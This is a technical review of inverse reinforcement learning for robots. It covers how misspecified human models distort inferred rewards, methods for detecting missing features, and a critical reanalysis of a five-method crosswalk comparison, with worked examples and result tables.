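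All three models can infer the wrong reward if they assume the wrong discount factor or dynamics. Suppose a person can get a coffee worth 1 from a nearby machine or one worth 3 from a machine two steps further on. With a discount factor of 0.5 per step, the better coffee is worth 0.75 to them when they choose, so with β = 1 they take the nearby one 56% of the time. A robot that knows the nearby coffee is worth 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the other is worth about 0.93, and will serve the worse coffee if it later has both within reach.

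These negative results concern exact agreement, so they leave open whether a slightly wrong discount factor causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure this error with a STARC distance. They call a model ε-robust to a given kind of person if every reward it could infer from that person's behaviour lies within ε of the true one. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the reward.

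### A small bias with a large effect

Hong and colleagues are more hopeful, although their first theorem shows that a slightly wrong model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half the largest possible.

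A small bias can cause a large inference error when it is concentrated where the data are. Suppose a person has θ = 1 and follows the robot's model, except that one push in a thousand lands in a range a millionth wide around 0.9. The KL divergence between this person and the model is only about 0.006, but the person's probability density is now highest at 0.9. If the only recorded push is 0.9, the robot infers θ ≈ 51. If the robot's model included the habit and the fact that only people with θ = 1 have it, the robot would infer θ = 1.

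Hong and colleagues regard such people as contrived, and the cart example supports their view. With unlimited pushes, the habit would barely affect the estimate, which would be 1.001. A broad bias, such as the false belief about how far the cart moves, is more worrying because more data doesn't reduce its effect.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which the error stays under control:

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(person ‖ model)]

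Here θ̂ is the estimate, and the divergence on the right is averaged over the states the person visits, under the true reward. The theorem assumes that the data determine a unique reward and that the log-likelihood curves downwards in the weights by at least c everywhere (strong log-concavity).

With unlimited data, the fitted weights can't predict the person better than a perfect model would, so moving from the true weights to the fitted ones raises the average log-likelihood by at most the divergence. Because of the curvature, the same move raises it by at least c/2 times the squared error. The squared error is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence, so reducing the divergence to a quarter halves the bound on the error.

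For the cart, if θ can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, c is about 0.0056. When the true β is 1.1 instead of 1, the theorem limits the error in θ to 0.88, and the actual error is 0.19. When the true β is 4, the limit is 10.6, which is larger than the whole range of θ, and the actual error is 2.88. The bound is therefore informative only when the model is already close to correct. It also leaves out sampling error. With finite data, the error is measured from the best fit under a correct model rather than from the true θ, so the estimate of 8.66 from one perfect push has zero error by this measure.

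Strong log-concavity requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises, it doesn't become more attractive again as the weight rises further. This condition can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up is best when the weight θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound the divergence for two specific biases, false beliefs about the dynamics and excessive discounting, but these bounds are too loose to use. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound is 750 for an error of only 0.01 in the believed dynamics. The bounds also grow with the number of actions, so they are infinite when the person's actions are continuous pushes.

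Experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. On three grids, simulated people chose between a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1, with lava along the way and a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some underestimated that chance, and others were short-sighted. The researchers computed the results exactly instead of sampling demonstrations, and small divergences always came with small errors in the inferred value of the goal. They found the same pattern in a spacecraft-landing game with continuous states and actions, where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly.

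For the test with human data, ten people played a version of the landing game with discrete actions. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these people, then gave the robot a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The closer the robot's model was to the human policy, the more accurately the robot inferred the pad's position.

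This is weaker evidence about people than it sounds, because the imitation policy stood in for the players and the robot's models were steps along a straight line towards it. A researcher improving a model of human behaviour has no such line to follow, and could correct one bias while making another worse. The evidence is also limited because the reward had only one unknown parameter.

Skalse and Abate also object that most real problems don't have a unique best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often strong log-concavity holds. The distance between weights can also mislead, because it counts harmless differences in scale and can be small even when two rewards favor opposite actions. Cart weights of 0.003 and 0.001 are very close to −0.003 and −0.001 but rank every push in the opposite order. The two groups' conclusions are compatible, since Hong and colleagues studied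 rewards with a single unknown parameter and Skalse and Abate allowed almost any reward. There is good reason for optimism when a robot learns a few weights on the right features, but much less when it learns a neural network reward.

### When a feature is missing

The robot's list of features can also be wrong. Suppose the cart robot's reward model omits effort and fits only −θ(u − 1)², with β = 1. With unlimited data from a person with θ = 3, the robot infers θ = 2.67 and predicts an average push of 1. It treats the person's deliberate stopping short as random error. If it then pushes the cart all the way to the mark for them, the regret is 0.25.

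*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot can detect that none of its candidate rewards explains what a person does. The robot estimates β together with the weights and treats β as a measure of its own confidence. It keeps the weights at unit length so that a change in their scale can't offset a change in β. If β is low even for the best-fitting weights, the robot can stop and ask, ignore the input or stay close to its prior. The last option needs no extra step, because at β = 0 every reward predicts the same behaviour and the posterior equals the prior.

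In one example, a robot arm carrying a cup modeled three features: efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot put most of its belief on the right weights and the highest β. A real person's less tidy demonstration led to the same weights with a lower β. When the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a distance the robot did not model, its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

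This takes too long to compute while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed its features by the same amount as the actual push u, and estimates

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose a push has two dimensions, λ = 1, and only downward force affects the one feature the robot knows, height. A push of 5 downwards and 1 sideways gives β̂ = 1. A push of 1 downwards and 5 sideways gives 0.04, because most of the effort went into something the robot can't account for.

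From earlier interactions with known goals, the robot has learned which values of β̂ are typical of pushes it can explain. It uses this to calculate a probability q that its features explain the new push, and scales the update from Bajcsy and colleagues' method accordingly:

θ_new = θ_old + αq[f(ξ_H) − f(ξ_R)]

With q = 1 this is the original rule, and with q = 0 the robot learns nothing. With q = 0.2, the correction that raised the cart estimate from 1 to 1.75 would raise it only to 1.15.

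Bobu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who twists a robot's arm to keep a mug upright, when the robot's reward function includes only height above the table. With the original rule, the robot learned a height preference that the person didn't have, and the arm's path began to oscillate. With the new rule, the robot estimated a low β̂ and left the weight almost unchanged. When the person was correcting the height, the robot learned the right weight with either rule.

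The method limits the damage but doesn't teach the robot about mugs. A low β could also mean that the person is clumsy. Some missing features barely lower β, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise. With unit-length weights, the cart robot would estimate β at 3.16 if it knew about effort and 2.67 if it didn't, a difference too small to give much warning. Comparing the predicted average push of 1 with the actual 0.75 would expose the problem much faster.

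### Asking about a neglected feature

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations say little about it. A person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at all sorts of distances, even though they would like the robot to keep away from it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May, model this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

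p(ξ) ∝ exp(Σₖ βₖθₖfₖ(ξ))

Only the product βₖθₖ affects behaviour, so the robot can't distinguish a person who doesn't care about the laptop (θₖ = 0) from one who wasn't paying attention to it (βₖ = 0).

The method looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it gives that feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones, and does the opposite for the other features. In simulation, this usually recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features.

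Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed its current behaviour first, or named the neglected feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward of the robot's preferred movements rose by 0.021 when it named the feature, fell by 0.018 when it gave no explanation, and fell by 0.016 when it showed its behaviour first.

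Much of this small gain came from the separate coefficients. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the robot worse, by 0.017. The three ways of asking no longer differed significantly once the coefficients were included. The explanation still matters because it justifies using those coefficients, since the robot has told the person what to attend to. People also often guessed the wrong feature when they only watched the robot. The explanations didn't reduce people's workload. Five people preferred them, and five preferred watching the robot first. The researchers always supplied the correct feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could find it by itself.

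### Priorities that change during a reach

All the methods so far give the person one set of weights for the whole movement. If the weights change, the inferred set is a compromise. Suppose a person makes half their cart pushes with θ = 1, averaging 0.5, and half with θ = 9, averaging 0.9. With unlimited data, the robot infers θ = 1.98 and predicts an average push of 0.66 throughout.

In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in recordings of two seated people reaching to touch a vertical bar. They modelled the arm with two joints and considered seven costs, including energy, joint torque and joint acceleration. They divided each reach into equal time windows, gave the costs separate weights in each window, and fitted the weights to ten reaches by one person from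 each of five starting postures. The table gives the average error in the predicted joint angles.

| Time windows | Weights per posture | Reaches used for fitting | Same person's other reaches | Second person's reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| 6 | 42 | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| 8 | 56 | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

Adding weights almost always improves the fit to the training data, so the last two columns are the important ones. Six windows cut the error by about 30% in both, which is reasonable evidence that one fixed weighting of these seven costs doesn't describe a whole reach. Eight windows reduced the error further for the same person but not for the second person, perhaps because the extra weights had begun to capture personal habits. The benefit also depended on the starting posture. From one posture, a single set of weights already predicted the same person's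 other reaches to within 3°, and six windows did slightly worse.

The learned weights put most emphasis on avoiding joint acceleration at the start and end of the reach. Mehrdad and colleagues interpret this as a person shifting between smoothness, effort and accuracy as the hand approaches the bar. A missing feature could produce the same pattern. If people care throughout about touching the bar gently, and none of the seven costs measures this, the fitted weights can reproduce the effect by penalising acceleration more heavily near the end. The two explanations predict different behaviour if something interrupts the reach. Weights that depend on elapsed time would penalise acceleration at the usual time even if the hand were still far from the bar, whereas a preference for a gentle touch would take effect only when the hand got there.

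## A five-method comparison at a simulated crosswalk

Mao and colleagues tested BISIRL, their two-loop algorithm, with a simulated person who acts on a reward they chose. This rules out human biases, which could always explain an apparent error in inferring a real person's reward. The researchers compared BISIRL with four other methods at a crosswalk, where the robot and the person want to reach different places without colliding.

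### The crossing

The robot and the person are points on a plane. At each step, each chooses a horizontal and a vertical velocity between −0.1 and 0.1 and moves by that amount. The person starts on the right, with x between 0.4 and 0.5 and y between −0.25 and 0.25, and has to reach a circle of radius 0.05 centred on (−0.5, 0). The robot's goal is a circle of the same size centred on (0, 0.5). The paper gives the robot a starting area that contains this goal, which is probably a misprint. By symmetry with the person, the robot should start at the bottom, with y between −0.5 and −0.4.

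In that case, each needs at least nine or ten steps to cross. If both head straight for their goals at full speed, they reach the middle at about the same time, after four or five steps, so one of them has to slow down or go round.

Both lose reward if they collide and aim to arrive as efficiently as possible. The paper does not give the formulas for the two rewards or the distance that counts as a collision, so readers cannot convert a difference in score into extra collisions or lost time.

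### What each method was given

The four other methods could not handle this task without changes, so Mao and colleagues gave them extra information or assumptions.

| Method | Information or assumption |
|---|---|
| Reference (multi-agent reinforcement learning) | Both true rewards |
| Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations in which the person and the robot both acted on their true rewards |
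| BISIRL | Interactions with the person, and the robot's true reward for each action |
| Cooperative | The assumption that the robot's reward is the same as the person's |
| Maximum-likelihood | Demonstrations in which the person acted on their true reward and the robot on its random initial one |

The cooperative method comes from Kleine Büning and colleagues, and the maximum-likelihood method from Zeng and colleagues, who designed it for a single agent in an environment with fixed dynamics.

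The comparison is unequal because only the reference, the multi-agent method and BISIRL had information about where the robot was supposed to go. Without it, the cooperative and maximum-likelihood methods would probably have done badly at the crosswalk even with a perfect estimate of the person's reward.

### Scores, collisions and arrivals

Mao and colleagues ran each method ten times. After every update, they used the current inferred rewards to train one policy for the robot and another for the person, ran the two policies together in the crosswalk simulation, and scored them with the true rewards. The person's score therefore measures how well the method's model of the person performs, not how well the simulated person would do alongside the robot.

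The table shows the average scores after the last update, with standard deviations.

| Method | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −20.22 ± 3.34 | −12.98 ± 4.78 |
| Multi-agent | −20.63 ± 1.07 | −13.52 ± 2.57 |
| BISIRL | −21.09 ± 1.87 | −13.16 ± 1.03 |
| Cooperative | −54.20 ± 4.61 | −38.09 ± 0.13 |
| Maximum-likelihood | −101.45 ± 21.22 | −41.40 ± 2.85 |

With BISIRL, the robot scored 0.87 below the reference. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2, so it could easily be due to chance, although the true gap could be as large as 3.5. The robot scored 34 below the reference with the cooperative method and 81 below it with maximum likelihood, and these gaps are far too large to be chance. These two methods modelled the person about equally badly and differed mainly in how the robot behaved. The cooperative method's score for the person hardly varied between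 runs, which suggests that it made the same mistake every time.

Collisions were rare at the start of training because random rewards made both policies wander. An agent that picks velocities at random drifts only about 0.18 in each direction over ten steps, less than half the distance to the middle. As the inferred rewards improved, both policies headed for their goals more directly and collided more often. Collisions then fell as the policies learned to avoid each other.

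The researchers counted the goal as reached only when both the robot and the person arrived. After about 100 updates, BISIRL and the multi-agent method had high arrival rates and few collisions, close to the reference on both measures. The cooperative and maximum-likelihood methods did not match the reference on either measure.

The temporary rise in collisions would be a serious problem with real people, because BISIRL collects new data in every round and would expose them to the robot's worst driving while it was still learning. The robot would have to do most of this learning in simulation or under a separate safety controller.

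Mao and colleagues interpret the low final collision rate as evidence that the robot learned to respect the person's right of way. But the person also loses reward in a collision, so collisions would be just as rare if the person always stopped for the robot. Measuring how long each of them waited would show who gave way.

### Good inference with the wrong scores

A robot can infer the person's reward perfectly and still fail to match the reference scores. In the cart game, the person's weight on reaching the mark is 3, the robot's is 8/3, and each is penalized for their own effort. This table omits the noise, and in every row the robot knows the person's reward exactly.

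| Robot's own reward | Person's push | Robot's push | Person's score | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| An initial one with no weight on the mark | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.17 |
| A copy of the person's | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A robot that keeps its initial reward leaves the person to move the cart alone. Its own score is higher than the reference because it saves effort. A robot that copies the person's reward ignores its own effort and pushes the cart all the way, which is ideal for the person but takes a lot of effort from the robot.

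At the crosswalk, a robot that adopts the person's reward gains nothing by reaching its own goal, so it has no reason to cross. This explains the robot's low score but not the person's. If the cooperative method had inferred the person's reward correctly, the robot would have kept out of the person's way, and the person should have scored at least as well as in the reference. The person's score was instead 25 lower, so unless the policy training failed, the method must also have inferred the wrong reward for the person.

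Mao and colleagues do not explain this second error. It may arise partly because the method assumes finite states and a robot that announces its policy first, whereas positions at the crosswalk are continuous and both agents move at once.

### Why maximum likelihood failed here

In the maximum-likelihood method's demonstrations, the robot acts on a random reward. The demonstrations therefore don't show where the robot should go, and a robot that learns its part from them learns to move aimlessly.

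The recordings probably also provide little information about how much the person dislikes collisions. A robot that wanders near its starting point seldom gets in the way, so the person rarely has to avoid it. The method must then predict how the person will react to a robot that crosses their path, without having observed this happen. The maze experiments by Kleine Büning and colleagues showed a similar weakness when the robot observed responses to only one policy.

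Mao and colleagues conclude that conventional inverse reinforcement learning is ill-suited to interaction because it ignores how the person and the robot influence each other. That is a fair criticism of learning from one fixed set of recordings, but not of maximum-likelihood estimation. BISIRL also uses maximum-likelihood inference in its inner loop, and it succeeds because it receives new interactions in every round and because its outer loop improves the robot's own reward. For the multi-agent method, which also did well, the paper cites the causal maximum-entropy work of Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood for linear rewards.

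Maximum likelihood also works well in the setting it was designed for. From a single demonstration of a simulated humanoid robot, Zeng and colleagues learned a policy that scored 5,390, compared with the demonstrator's 5,351. The method did less well when the dynamics changed. The disabled four-legged robot scored 222 when they trained it directly on the healthy robot's demonstration, compared with 320 when they trained it on the true reward. At the crosswalk, a robot that changes its policy also changes the dynamics the person faces, so old recordings can cause similar errors.

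A fairer comparison would give the maximum-likelihood method the robot's true reward and let it collect new interactions after each update. Any remaining gap would show how much BISIRL's outer loop adds. Another useful baseline would be a robot that maximises its own reward with ordinary reinforcement learning and treats the person as part of the environment. Without this baseline, the experiment can't show whether inferring the person's reward helped the robot cross.

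### Three other games

The researchers ran the same five methods on three other simulated games, which help separate the effects of a false assumption from those of a faulty implementation.

| Method | Particle game, two agents | Particle game, adversary | StarCraft, shared score | Network security, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.03 ± 1.66 | −18.91 ± 2.01 | 19.01 ± 0.13 | −16.96 ± 1.45 |
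| Multi-agent | 5.12 ± 4.08 | −20.37 ± 4.27 | 18.89 ± 0.20 | −17.08 ± 3.21 |
| BISIRL | 4.84 ± 1.81 | −19.53 ± 2.50 | 18.87 ± 0.27 | −17.38 ± 3.59 |
| Cooperative | 7.59 ± 0.53 | −13.05 ± 1.32 | 18.94 ± 0.48 | −21.68 ± 0.84 |
| Maximum-likelihood | 13.09 ± 0.25 | −22.19 ± 2.32 | 17.56 ± 0.94 | −20.13 ± 0.13 |

In the StarCraft test, two units fight a stronger enemy that the game controls. One unit plays the person's role and knows the reward, while the other has to learn it. Both earn reward for damaging and defeating the enemy, so the cooperative method's assumption of a shared reward holds. The method scored almost exactly as well as the reference, and its win rate over 100 trials converged to the same level. Maximum likelihood still fell short on both measures. The cooperative method's result is good evidence that its implementation works and that its assumption caused at least part of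 its failure at the crosswalk.

The security test is close to the opposite case. An attacker tries to take over a network of eight machines while a defender, in the robot's role, blocks connections between them. The defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's, apart from a penalty for blocking. The cooperative method scored lowest on this test, below maximum likelihood.

The particle game results need more careful interpretation because the methods that failed scored highest. Two agents play the robot's role and know which of two landmarks is the target. An adversary plays the person's role and wants to reach the target but doesn't know which landmark it is. At each step, the agents' reward is the adversary's distance from the target minus the closer agent's distance from it. States and actions are continuous, as in the crosswalk simulation.

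The agents scored 13.09 with maximum likelihood, far above the reference score of 5.03. The description of the game suggests that both sides are scored on the same landmark. If so, adding their scores cancels the adversary's distance and leaves only the agents' distance. On that assumption, 4.78 of the agents' extra 8.06 points came from being closer to the target and 3.28 from the adversary staying further away. But this adversary was a policy trained on the inferred reward. The real adversary tries to reach the target, so the agents could not count on those 3.28 points against it.

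With the cooperative method, both sides scored above the reference. The same calculation suggests that everyone moved closer to the target, as if the agents had stopped trying to hide it. The reference is the result of two players pursuing their own rewards, so either can score above it, although Mao and colleagues describe it as the best achievable performance. A score far from the reference in either direction is equally a sign of a wrong model.

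BISIRL came close to the reference in all three games, taking 50 updates to do so in the particle game. The crosswalk result is therefore less likely to depend on something peculiar to the crosswalk task.

### How close were the inferred rewards?

The paper compares scores and behaviour but reports no direct distance between the inferred and true rewards, such as an error in the weights or an EPIC distance. The true rewards were available, so the researchers could have calculated one.

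This omission matters because BISIRL's joint policy depends only on the sum of the two rewards, so BISIRL could assign part of the person's dislike of collisions to the robot's reward without changing the scores. The person's score of −13.16 is therefore good evidence that BISIRL learned how two such parties cross a road, but only weak evidence that it learned what the person wants.

A transfer test would reveal more. The researchers could move the simulated person's goal, or replace the robot with one that never gives way, and check whether the inferred reward still predicted what the person did. They would also have to repeat the experiment with real people, who may hesitate, misjudge the robot's speed or change their minds halfway across.

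### The missing Bayesian method

None of the five methods outputs an uncertainty for its estimate of the person's reward. A Bayesian method would have been particularly informative with the maximum-likelihood demonstrations. If the person never came near the robot, the posterior over how much they dislike collisions should have stayed about as wide as the prior, and the robot could have kept its distance until further data narrowed the posterior.

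Two Bayesian methods are suitable starting points. Kleine Büning and colleagues developed a Bayesian version of their cooperative method that infers the reward and the rationality coefficient together. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply Bayesian inference to several interacting agents and warn against assuming that an agent's actions directly reflect its personal reward. A pedestrian who waits for a robot may be afraid of being hit or may just be polite, and the crosswalk scores cannot distinguish these motives.

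A robot can also steer the interaction towards moments that reveal the person's goal, as Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, propose. Their robot starts with a list of possible goals and a set of likely policies for each. For every state s, it calculates

M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ(a | s), πⱼ(a | s))

where the sum covers every pair of goals, πᵢ is the average policy of a person with goal i, and D measures how different two distributions are. A high value means that the person's next action will say a lot about their goal.

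Pancakes and muffins, for example, both begin with mixing batter, so watching someone mix it does not help the robot tell which one they are making. If the robot mixes the batter itself, the person's next step may be to pick up a frying pan or a muffin tin. Suppose someone making pancakes picks up the pan 90% of the time and someone making muffins does so 10% of the time. Seeing the person pick up the pan then raises the probability of pancakes from 50% to 90%.

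The robot plans several steps ahead and balances this information against progress on the task. Ghose and colleagues tested it in simulation and on real robots, using a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals and a game of hide-and-seek. They found that the robot inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than it did with the other methods they tested. However, the person and the robot took turns, and the robot planned over a discrete description of the task. At the crosswalk, the person and the robot move at the same time, and the person's next velocity can take any value in a continuous range.
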